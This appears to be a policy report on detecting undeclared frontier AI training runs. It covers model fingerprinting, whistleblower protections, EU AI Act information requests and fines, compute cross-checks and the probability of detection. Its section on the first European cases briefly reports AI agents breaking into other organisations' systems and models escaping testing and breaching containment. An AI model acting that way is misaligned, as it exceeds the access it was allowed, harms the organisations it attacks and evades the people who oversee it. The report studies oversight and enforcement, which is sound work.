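In March 2026, the American company Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing code, without naming the model it was built on. A user noticed that the software was sending requests to a model whose internal name included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The name suggested that Cursor had applied reinforcement learning to Kimi K2.5, an openly available model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Vibecoded's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot's head of pretraining said his team had found that Composer's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's.

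An identical tokenizer is weaker evidence than matching weights because a developer can reuse a tokenizer in a model trained from scratch. In this case, Cursor soon confirmed the model's origin, so no further tests were needed. Its vice-president Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A Moonshot employee had at first questioned the licence, but the company then congratulated Cursor and described an "authorized commercial partnership" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on a large dataset of mostly code, followed by reinforcement learning.

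In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on the same Kimi model. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) reports that Cursor's own training made up 85% of the total compute this time. A perfect fingerprint would trace both Composer models to Kimi K2.5 but would not show that Cursor's share of the compute differed between them.

Suppose the base model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, half the EU's threshold. If that was a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute, the total would be 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it was 15% of Composer 2.5's total, that total would be about 3.3 × 10^25. Both models would exceed the threshold although the base model did not, and the compute Cursor itself added would have grown from 1.5 × 10^25 to about 2.8 × 10^25. An official could learn these proportions only from the company or from records of the chips it used.

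A developer could therefore truthfully say it adapted a published model and still have done a very large training run. Fingerprints are more useful for detecting a false claim about a model's parent than for showing how much training came afterwards.

None of these methods works on a model that its developer keeps entirely in-house, whether or not the law covers the model, because outsiders have no weights to compare or outputs to study. A leak can make the methods usable. Zhu and colleagues used the leaked weights of Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral, to trace it to Meta's Llama 2 70B.

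## Whistleblowers and other insiders

A developer that trains a model for its own use, at a data centre it already uses for lawful work, leaves outsiders very little to examine. But a single engineer who worked on the training run could tell a regulator how many chips it used and for how long.

### Who knows about a training run

A large training run needs many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in published reports on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. The companies define "contributor" differently, and the reports' lists probably leave out many others who could report a violation. The GPT-4 count, for example, excludes staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computing infrastructure.

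Few of these people would know enough on their own to recognise an undeclared run. Baker and colleagues list the kinds of staff who would have information about a violation, and the table shows what some of them would probably know.

| Insider | Probably knows | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer on the training team | Number of chips, length of the run, size of the model | Whether anyone notified the regulator |
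| Company lawyer | Which notices the company has filed | How much compute the run used |
| Finance or purchasing staff | The bill for chips or cloud services | Whether the chips were training a model |
| Engineer at the cloud company | The customer's chips, hours and network layout | What the model is and whether the customer declared it |
| Data centre technician | How much equipment is on site and who uses it | What the chips are computing |

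An engineer in Europe can use a public list to help check whether an employer has disclosed a model. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's absence from the list would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the Commission may still be reviewing a notice or keeping some details confidential.

### Reporting to the EU AI Office

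The Commission's AI Office opened a reporting tool for insiders at the end of November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a developer, including employees, contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can attach documents and remain anonymous. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within 14 whether it can handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. In an exceptional case, the start-up's 145-day run could finish before the feedback was due.

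The European Commission's whistleblower tool accepts reports of possible breaches of the duties on general-purpose models, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, so a missing notice should qualify. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page says people can also answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox. Anyone without a professional connection has to use a separate complaints channel and give their name, according to the Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*.

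People who used the tool in its first eight months relied mainly on its confidentiality for protection. Since 2 August 2026, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects whistleblowers, has also covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects current and former employees, job applicants, contractors and suppliers' staff. They need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true, and may report a suspicion about another organisation they deal with through work. An engineer at the cloud company that rents 2,000 chips to the start-up could therefore report the start-up.

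Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, explain that an employer who dismisses or demotes someone after they make a report must show that the report was not the reason. If a court finds retaliation, remedies include reinstatement and back pay. People may disclose trade secrets only if doing so is necessary to expose a violation and serves the public interest. These protections depend on national laws, and a 2024 Commission report found that several countries still needed to improve theirs.

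Koivula and Koch also find it unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. Insiders matter most in these cases, but an engineer who reports an undeclared in-house model may turn out to have reported something lawful. The directive can still protect someone who was wrong about a breach, but the engineer would be relying on a court to agree that the belief was reasonable.

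### California and New York

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who tell a government agency about a suspected violation of state or federal law. SB 53 adds protection for "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Covered employees may also report a catastrophic danger when nobody has broken the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The definition of "covered employee" could include most staff whose work relates to safety or only a small team, and LawAI expects a court may have to decide which.

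Early drafts of SB 53 also covered contractors and board members. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the final amendment removed them, although contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. The article overstates the change when it says that the law now protects only covered employees, because the text published by FindLaw preserves other employees' right to report violations of SB 53 under the general law. A cloud company's staff would have to rely on the general law too, since SB 53's whistleblower section binds only frontier developers.

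A covered employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted anyway. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is small for a company with revenue above $500 million. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the statute for not providing compensatory or punitive damages, though LawAI thinks an employee could recover damages under existing labour law.

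California does not require developers to announce training runs, so an engineer who tells the state about an unannounced run of 10^26 FLOP has not reported a violation. To gain whistleblower protection, the engineer would need to connect the run to a breach of another duty, such as a false public statement about catastrophic risk. A covered employee could instead report the danger itself, but would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the run posed a catastrophic risk.

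An engineer in San Francisco who knows their company failed to give the European Commission a required notice is in an especially weak position. California's law covers violations of state and federal law, not European law. Koivula and Koch say the EU directive requires a working relationship governed by EU law, which a Californian contract probably does not create. The engineer could still use the AI Office's tool anonymously, but might have no protection if the employer worked out who made the report. Since most leading developers are American, this gap affects many of the people best placed to report a missing notice.

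New York will be better suited to reports about unregistered developers when its register opens in January 2027, because a large developer that fails to file will have broken state law. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law, unlike California's, covers contractors. But the law concerns the practices of a person's own employer, so it may not protect a cloud engineer who reports a customer.

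### Bills in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect more AI workers than California law does. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a security vulnerability or violation in good faith, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. A worker who suffered retaliation could get the job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill in committee in June 2026. Even if the bill passes, failing to report a training run would not alone violate federal law.

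The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people for tips about illegal chip exports. The Senate passed it in May and sent it to the House, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate passes Rounds’ bill to crack down on smuggling of U.S. chips*. The House does not appear to have voted on it since. An analysis in Lawfare says informants would receive 10% to 30% of any resulting penalty, along with confidentiality and protection against retaliation. Export penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, so a tip about a $100 million shipment could earn $20 million to $60 million. In its *Issue Brief*, IAPS expects the penalties to cover the programme's costs.

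The bill would not reward someone for reporting an undeclared training run on lawfully purchased chips, but it could indirectly expose an undeclared run that used smuggled chips.

### What tips have achieved in other fields

The export bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* reports that it has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. At the maximum rate, that implies penalties of at least $6.7 billion.

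Most whistleblower tips to the SEC do not lead to an award. In fiscal year 2023, the agency received 18,354 tips and awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people, including $279 million to one person. That is about one recipient for every 270 tips, although awards often come years after the tip.

Tips are also the most common way for companies to discover fraud by their own staff. In a 2024 study of 1,921 cases, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found that 43% were discovered through a tip, and about half of those tips came from employees. But the employer was the victim in these cases and usually wanted to know about the fraud, whereas an employer that has hidden a training run would be the offender.

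A closer comparison is a study by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales of 216 alleged frauds by large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money recovered for the government, employees exposed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference suggests that rewards encourage employees to come forward, though health care may differ in other ways. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their responsibilities changed.

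None of these percentages is a detection rate, because the studies include only frauds that somebody discovered. Insiders can keep a secret for years. From about 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Engineers and managers knew, but regulators began investigating only after outside researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road in 2014.

An AI regulator would also struggle to match the SEC's rewards, because they depend on large fines. At the SEC's rate of 10% to 30%, New York's penalty for a year off the register would yield a reward of only $36,500 to $109,500, and few well-paid engineers would risk their careers for that. Fines under the EU's AI Act could support larger rewards, but the EU does not offer any. The Act allows fines on general-purpose model providers of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so 30%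 of the maximum fine would be at least €4.5 million.

### What AI staff have disclosed

AI workers have already taken safety concerns outside their companies. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing GPT-4 in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft at first disputed the account. The case resembles a failure to declare a training run, but it involved the release of a model and a rule the companies had set themselves.

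OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of its researchers, in April 2024, after he sent the board a memo about weak security. He said the memo was a major reason for his firing, which OpenAI denied. That June, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet illegal.

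None of these cases concerned an undeclared training run, and there appears to be no public case of an insider reporting one. This is weak evidence about whether insiders would, because the duties are new and the AI Office could have received tips that it kept confidential.

### Why insiders might not report

Kokotajlo's departure also showed how contracts can keep people quiet. OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not take back anyone's shares. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, says such agreements still discourage people from approaching the government.

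A contract cannot override the EU directive's protections, and SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop covered employees from making protected reports. But an engineer may not know this, or may not want to test it in court against a wealthy employer.

A developer could also limit the secret to a small, loyal team. If each of n people who know about a violation has the same independent chance p of reporting it, then:

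chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 1% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does is about 94% for 287 people but only 18% for 20. Nobody has measured this probability for AI staff, and it is unlikely to be the same for everyone. A developer can try to lower it by choosing people who share its aims, giving them valuable equity and telling others only what they need to know. An anonymous channel also protects people less in a team of 20, because the employer has few people to suspect.

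Baker and colleagues say they do not know how well whistleblower programmes would work against a determined effort of this kind, but they point out that avoiding other detection methods usually takes more accomplices. Hiding a data centre involves builders and suppliers, and falsifying measurements takes specialists, any of whom could report it.

Automation may reduce the number of people who know about an undisclosed training run. Baker and colleagues expect some human involvement to continue, for example in management and data centre maintenance. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems used for engineering to refuse to help with violations and to try to report them. A developer could remove that training, but would need people to do it.

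Many staff may not know that a threshold exists or whether their company has filed a notice. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees check the declarations that relate to their own work. An employee would read them on a supervised computer whose screen neither the employer nor the inspector could see, and could then tell the inspector privately if something was wrong. An engineer who had worked on 2,000 chips for 145 days would notice a declaration that listed only 800 chips.

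Regulators can manage the problem of false tips by checking them before acting. A rival or an angry former employee might invent a training run, and rewards could encourage this. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only for allegations that investigators can confirm independently. The EU directive also requires countries to penalise people who knowingly report false information. The number of tips can be a nuisance too. In fiscal year 2024, two people sent the SEC more than 14,000 of the roughly 25,000 tips it received. An AI regulator could ask each informant for details it can check, such as the cluster, the dates and the number of chips.

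### Interviewing researchers

Inspectors could question staff instead of waiting for someone to come forward. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes interviews, under an international agreement, with researchers who have the skills to do prohibited work. The paper estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant AI researchers, few enough to make interviews feasible. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

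Baker and colleagues suggest that a developer's staff regularly visit a nearby office controlled by the inspectors. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Inspectors could check the visitors against publications and social media to make sure the developer had not sent impostors or left out important people. Sending everyone would be impractical at a company as large as Amazon's cloud business, which has about 100,000 employees, so inspectors would have to choose the people most likely to have relevant information.

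People who have agreed on a false story may be able to keep to it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that even weak lie detection could help decide whom to investigate further. The US National Research Council's 2003 review of polygraphs gives a strong reason to doubt this. In its example, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies, and a test sensitive enough to catch eight of them also flags about 1,600 innocent people. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

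Routine interviews would also put people under suspicion because of their skills rather than anything they had done. A researcher might have to choose between answering questions that could lead to prosecution and appearing to hide something. Foreign researchers, whose visas may depend on their employer, would find it especially hard to refuse. Such scrutiny can affect a whole group. The US Justice Department's China Initiative investigated economic espionage and researchers' undisclosed ties to China, and was ended in 2022 after critics accused it of ethnic bias. In a 2023 survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers.

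These objections are strongest against questioning every researcher under a treaty. A regulator enforcing a notification law could interview only people connected to a specific suspicion, allow them a lawyer, and limit its questions to the size, dates and purpose of training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also offers a less intrusive option, in which at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organisation is not doing prohibited work. If the statement covered undisclosed training runs, a developer hiding one would have to find several employees willing to sign a false statement.

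## Turning a suspicion into a proven violation

A tip from an engineer or an unexplained cloud bill can give a regulator a lead, but it is rarely enough to justify a fine. Suppose the EU's AI Office hears that the start-up trained a model on its 2,000 chips for six months, which comes to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and sells it in Europe without having notified the Commission. To fine the start-up for the missing notice, the Commission would have to establish everything in this table.

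| What the Commission must show | Possible evidence | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Training took more than 10^25 FLOP | Training logs, chip-hours, parameter and token counts | The estimate uses the wrong inputs |
| The AI Act covers the model | Sales and contracts in Europe | The model was only for research or internal use |
| The notice was missing or late | The Commission's own files | The two-week deadline had not started |
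| The failure was intentional or negligent | Budgets and emails from before the run | The company made an honest mistake in counting |

The last requirement comes from Article 101 of the Act. A budget that set aside enough chip-hours for 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would be strong evidence, because it would show that before training began, the start-up expected to cross the threshold.

### From a lead to a request

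The Commission's panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, can formally raise a suspicion by sending the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90. It may do so if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for systemic risk, which include the compute threshold. Article 18 of the panel's rules requires a simple majority of its members to agree. The alert must explain the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may draw on information the panel gathered itself, such as an estimate of training compute from benchmark scores. It must also give a point of contact for the developer, so someone must already have identified the developer. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert yet.

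Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain, but the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers only breaches of Articles 53 to 55, not the duty to notify in Article 52. A customer of the start-up could still complain about missing technical documentation, and officials might then discover the missing notice.

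The AI Office usually holds technical compliance dialogues with a developer before it uses formal powers. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice". If they don't settle the matter, the Commission can use Article 91 to request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for false answers. The start-up could reply through its lawyers but would remain responsible for what they said.

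The Commission can use Article 91 only on the model's provider, not on the cloud company that rented out the chips or the utility that supplied the electricity. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the Commission could obtain cloud companies' data at all, and warned that these companies might resist to protect their customers' confidentiality. Unlike the Commission's competition officials, AI Office staff have no power under the Act to search a developer's premises. The investigators therefore depend heavily on what the suspect sends them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes information requests as the foundation of the whole enforcement system because the office can't tell whether a company complied without reliable facts about how it trained its model.

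### Checking whether the figures agree

If developers report training compute by both standard methods, as Erben and colleagues recommend, officials can compare the two results with each other and with the electricity the training would have needed:

energy = chip-hours × power per chip

Suppose a developer declares 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. Its documentation lists 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which imply 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 4.5 times the declared figure. If the developer used H100s at 40% utilisation, and each drew about 1.45 kilowatts including its share of the other equipment's power, the two figures would have these consequences.

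| | Declared compute | Compute implied by size and data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours | 5.6 million | 25 million |
| Rent at $2 an hour | $11 million | $50 million |
| Electricity | 8 gigawatt-hours | 36 gigawatt-hours |

Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, while Erben and colleagues call a tenfold gap implausible. A 4.5-fold gap falls between these, so it would give officials good reason to ask more questions but would not yet prove the declaration false.

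At least three innocent mistakes or misunderstandings could produce a gap of that size:

- The model may be a mixture of experts. If it used only 89 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the formula would give 8 × 10^24 FLOP.
- The 15 trillion tokens may describe the data the developer collected, of which it used only 3.3 trillion for training. This would also give 8 × 10^24.
- The developer may have started from another company's model and declared only the training it added. The declaration would then be too low, because the EU counts cumulative compute, but the developer might not have meant to deceive anyone.

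The regulator should therefore ask first for the model's configuration file, which shows how many parameters it uses per token, and for the training logs. Training proceeds in steps, each of which processes a fixed batch of tokens, so the logs provide a way to check the token count:

training tokens = tokens per step × number of steps

At 16 million tokens per step, training on 3.3 trillion tokens would take about 208,000 steps, and training on 15 trillion would take about 938,000. Developers save copies of a model during training and usually label them with the step number, so a copy from step 900,000 would be hard to reconcile with a claim of 3.3 trillion tokens. If the developer said it had adapted an existing model, officials would want to know which one and how much compute its original training took.

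Regulators could then request the invoices for the chips. A bill for 25 million chip-hours would support the higher estimate, although the developer might have used some of those hours for inference or failed experiments. Electricity records are the least precise of the three checks, but they can still reveal a large inconsistency. If the site used only 8 gigawatt-hours, 25 million H100-hours would average about 320 watts per chip, including its supporting equipment, but an H100 alone can draw 700 watts.

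A developer could defeat the comparison by falsifying all its records in the same way. If it reported 3.3 trillion tokens, 5.6 million chip-hours and 8 gigawatt-hours, every method would give an estimate of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspecting the model would confirm the 400 billion parameters but not reveal the number of tokens. To expose the lie, officials would need evidence the developer had not prepared, such as the cloud company's own usage records or a statement from an engineer who worked on the run.

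Falsifying the records would also expose the developer to a second charge. Under Article 101, the maximum fine for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information is the same as for breaking the Act's other rules. If a genuine training log later contradicted the developer's answers, the false answer could be easier for officials to prove than the missing notice, because they would not have to settle which operations count towards the threshold.

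### Examining and designating the model

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. RGPD's *Article 92* allows this only when documents don't provide enough information or when the office is investigating systemic risks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, among other things. They can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have and make the developer turn off any logging that would record what they examined.

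Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert had with the developer or its rivals in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object if it doubts the expert's independence.

In a case about an undeclared run, access to the weights would probably help the most. Officials could count the parameters and use fingerprint tests to check a claim that the model came from an older one. The regulation's non-exhaustive list does not mention the cluster on which the developer trained the model. Training may also have ended months earlier, and the cluster may since have been used for other work.

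The Commission can bring a model under the rules without proving that anyone broke them. Under Article 52, if it learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody reported to it, it may designate the model as one that poses such risk. It can rely on criteria other than compute, such as the number of users, so it could designate the 400-billion-parameter model while the argument over the 4.5-fold gap continued. The developer would then have to assess and reduce the model's risks. According to the official summary of the article, the developer could ask the Commission to reconsider only after six months and with new evidence.

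Designation is therefore the quicker route for a regulator whose main concern is safety. But it does not punish a developer for staying silent, so a developer that expected nothing worse than designation might wait until someone noticed its model.

### From preliminary findings to a fine

To impose a fine, the Commission has to follow a formal procedure under the 2026 regulation and Article 101:

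1. It opens proceedings against the developer. It may already have requested information or evaluated the model.
2. It sends the developer its preliminary findings.
3. The developer gets at least 21 days to reply in writing, with up to 50 pages of argument plus supporting evidence.
4. On request, the Commission gives the developer access to the file, with protection for confidential information.
5. It either closes the case or adopts a decision, taking into account how serious the violation was and how long it lasted.

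The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The regulation sets no overall deadline for the Commission to finish.

Access to the file can expose a whistleblower. The developer receives every document that the preliminary findings mention, with confidential parts removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can usually see the unredacted versions under strict terms. If only 20 people knew about the run, even a redacted document might reveal which of them supplied it. Investigators therefore have good reason to use a tip to decide what to request, and then to build the case on the documents they receive.

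In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do so, it must find an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A missing notice alone would probably not meet that standard, but evidence that an undeclared model was helping people attack hospitals might.

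The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. For a continuing violation, the five years begin only when the violation ends. A failure to notify arguably continues until the developer files the notice, in which case the developer could not avoid a fine by waiting for the deadline to pass.

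For any company with worldwide turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million, roughly what the start-up's chips cost to rent. But the Commission must keep the fine proportionate, and might set it far lower for a small company that misunderstood the rules.

### Powers in California and New York

California's attorney general has fewer tools designed for AI. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. State law allows the office to subpoena documents and testimony before it files a case, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU's procedure for evaluating models. Since SB 53 does not require developers to announce training runs, the attorney general would have to pursue a different violation, such as a developer's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

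New York's Department of Financial Services will have a simpler task when its register opens in January 2027, because it can check its own records for a company's filing. If there is none, it would still have to show that the company was a large developer and so had to register. The department regularly demands records from banks and insurers, but its powers over AI developers will depend partly on rules it has not yet written. It can impose the daily penalty for a missing filing itself, while the state's attorney general can seek the larger penalties in court.

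Regulators are unlikely to discover an obscure developer through New York's register, because the state's law, like California's, reserves its main duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which are usually well known already. The EU's threshold has no revenue test, so it can apply to a start-up that officials have never heard of.

### The first European cases

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes that the office assumed in its questions that companies had already checked whether their models counted as general-purpose or posed systemic risk.

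Two days later, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevented theft of their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered earlier informal questions, how they complied with copyright rules. If a company ignores a request, Euractiv reports, the Commission can send another and then fine it for not replying.

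The copyright requests show how a regulator can find missing paperwork with little effort. Officials can check a known company's website for a public summary and write to the company if there isn't one. This method would not work for an unannounced model, because officials would not know which company's website to check.

By September, attention had moved to the incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that it was uncertain whether the Act covered models that had escaped from testing. That uncertainty would also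 affect a case about an undeclared in-house model.

The scientific panel contributed questions to the next round of requests. OpenAI and Anthropic had to describe every time their models had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed since, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer under these rules or designated a model that nobody had notified it about.

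In an open letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They call on the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including compute figures, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### The complaint about OpenAI in California

The best-known allegation under SB 53 is against OpenAI. In September 2026, The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, published an analysis alleging that the company had broken the law at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published the safety framework the law requires, which promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a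 preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing those ratings.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal document, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer framework explained how its existing practices matched legal requirements. The Midas Project replies that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. It is easy to verify that the ratings are missing, but no court appears to have decided whether their absence is a violation. If all three allegations were upheld, each as a single violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

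The watchdog compared a document OpenAI had published with the reports that accompanied its models, so it needed no subpoena or inside source. This is a good way to hold a known developer to its promises, but it works only if the developer has released both the promises and the models.

### China's search for unfiled services

China provides the clearest example of a regulator acting against AI services that had not filed. In April 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI, with unfiled public services among its first targets. In June, it said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, chatbots and small programs that run inside larger apps. That total includes products that broke other rules, such as tools that create fake nude images, so it does not show how many were unfiled.

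By comparison, only 346 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of March 2025. Many of the 3,500 products were probably small applications built on somebody else's model, so that count is weak evidence of how many companies had secretly trained their own.

The regulator can find unfiled services because it publishes a list of those that have filed and requires products to display the name and filing number of the model they use. An official can open an app, look for the number and check it against the list. Local internet offices also inspect websites in their area. In 2024, officials in Chongqing found a local company offering ChatGPT to the public without a security assessment or filing, and ordered it to stop.

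The authorities may not have known about some of these services until an inspector came across them, which makes China's campaign closer to a search for unregistered developers than anything in Europe or the United States. But the services were public, so they were much easier to spot than a model kept in a laboratory.

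## How likely an evader is to be caught

Nobody knows what share of undeclared training runs regulators would catch, because the reporting duties are new and there appears to be no confirmed case of a hidden run from which to calculate a rate. But simple arithmetic shows how several weak detection methods can combine into a strong one, and which evaders they would still miss.

### Combining several chances

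Suppose that in any one year a regulator has a 20% chance of finding a hidden run through cloud records, a 30% chance of hearing about it from an insider, and a 40% chance of identifying the developer from public traces such as job postings. (These figures are purely illustrative.) If the three methods succeed or fail independently, the run stays hidden only when all of them fail:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

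The chance that all three fail in a given year is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 34%, so the chance of detection is 66%. Over two years, all three would have to fail twice, so the chance of detection rises to 89%.

However, the start-up with 2,000 chips would finish its run in 145 days. If detection is equally likely at any time of year, the regulator has only about a 35% chance of finding the run before it ends. After that, a power meter can no longer detect the run, though the invoices, the staff and perhaps a released model could still reveal it. The regulator may well penalise the developer eventually, but it would probably be too late to stop the training.

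### Shared blind spots

The formula overstates the chance of catching an evader if the same evaders escape every method. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, reviewed ten methods and found none of them foolproof. They recommend combining methods so that a violation goes undetected only if all of them miss it. A careful evader makes that more likely. For example, a developer that tells very few people about a run has fewer potential whistleblowers and probably advertises fewer jobs.

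Suppose half of all evaders are careful and no method catches them, while the three methods have yearly chances of 40%, 60% and 80% of catching each careless evader. The averages across all evaders are still 20%, 30% and 40%, but the regulator now catches only 48% of evaders in a year instead of 66%, and 50% in two years instead of 89%. The second year adds little because the regulator catches nearly all the careless evaders in the first year and cannot catch the careful ones.

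The power-meter simulations by Kimpson and colleagues show the same effect. Their test caught 44% of the best-concealed runs in the first hour. If each later hour had been an independent chance to catch a run, the test would have caught practically all of them within a day. It caught only 87% in that time because it kept missing the same runs.

A regulator gains more from a method with different weaknesses than from another version of one it already has. A second power sensor is no help at a site nobody knows about, but a technician's tip could reveal the site.

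### When violations are rare

Suppose cloud companies have 1,000 large customers, two of which are hiding a training run. A test that detects 95% of hidden runs and raises false alarms on 1% of innocent customers would flag about two evaders and ten innocent companies:

share of flags that are correct = evaders flagged ÷ all customers flagged

That share is about 16%, so a flagged customer is probably innocent, even though the test is very accurate.

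Adding tests makes this worse if a single alarm is enough to flag a customer. Three independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 30 innocent customers. The regulator could wait until two methods agreed, which would remove nearly all the false alarms. But in the example with chances of 20%, 30% and 40%, the chance of at least two methods succeeding in the same year is only 21%.

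A better approach is to act on the first flag, but only by requesting information. The regulator could ask all 12 companies what they were running and request supporting records. A company serving a chatbot can show requests from its users and matching internet traffic. A laboratory running a climate simulation can show its software and results, and a developer that stayed below the threshold can produce its training logs. If this check caught 90% of the flagged evaders and wrongly kept 5% of the innocent companies under suspicion, an average of about 1.7 evaders and 0.5 innocent companies would remain. About 77% of the companies still under suspicion would be evaders.

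The second check has to use different evidence from the first. If two classifiers both relied on the chips' power draw, both might mistake an inference service with an unusually steady load for a training run.

### Assessments of the whole system

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed account of how the methods could work together. They propose six layers: security features in chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, is meant to verify compliance on its own, with the others as backup. They treat satellite images and public records as less robust supplements.

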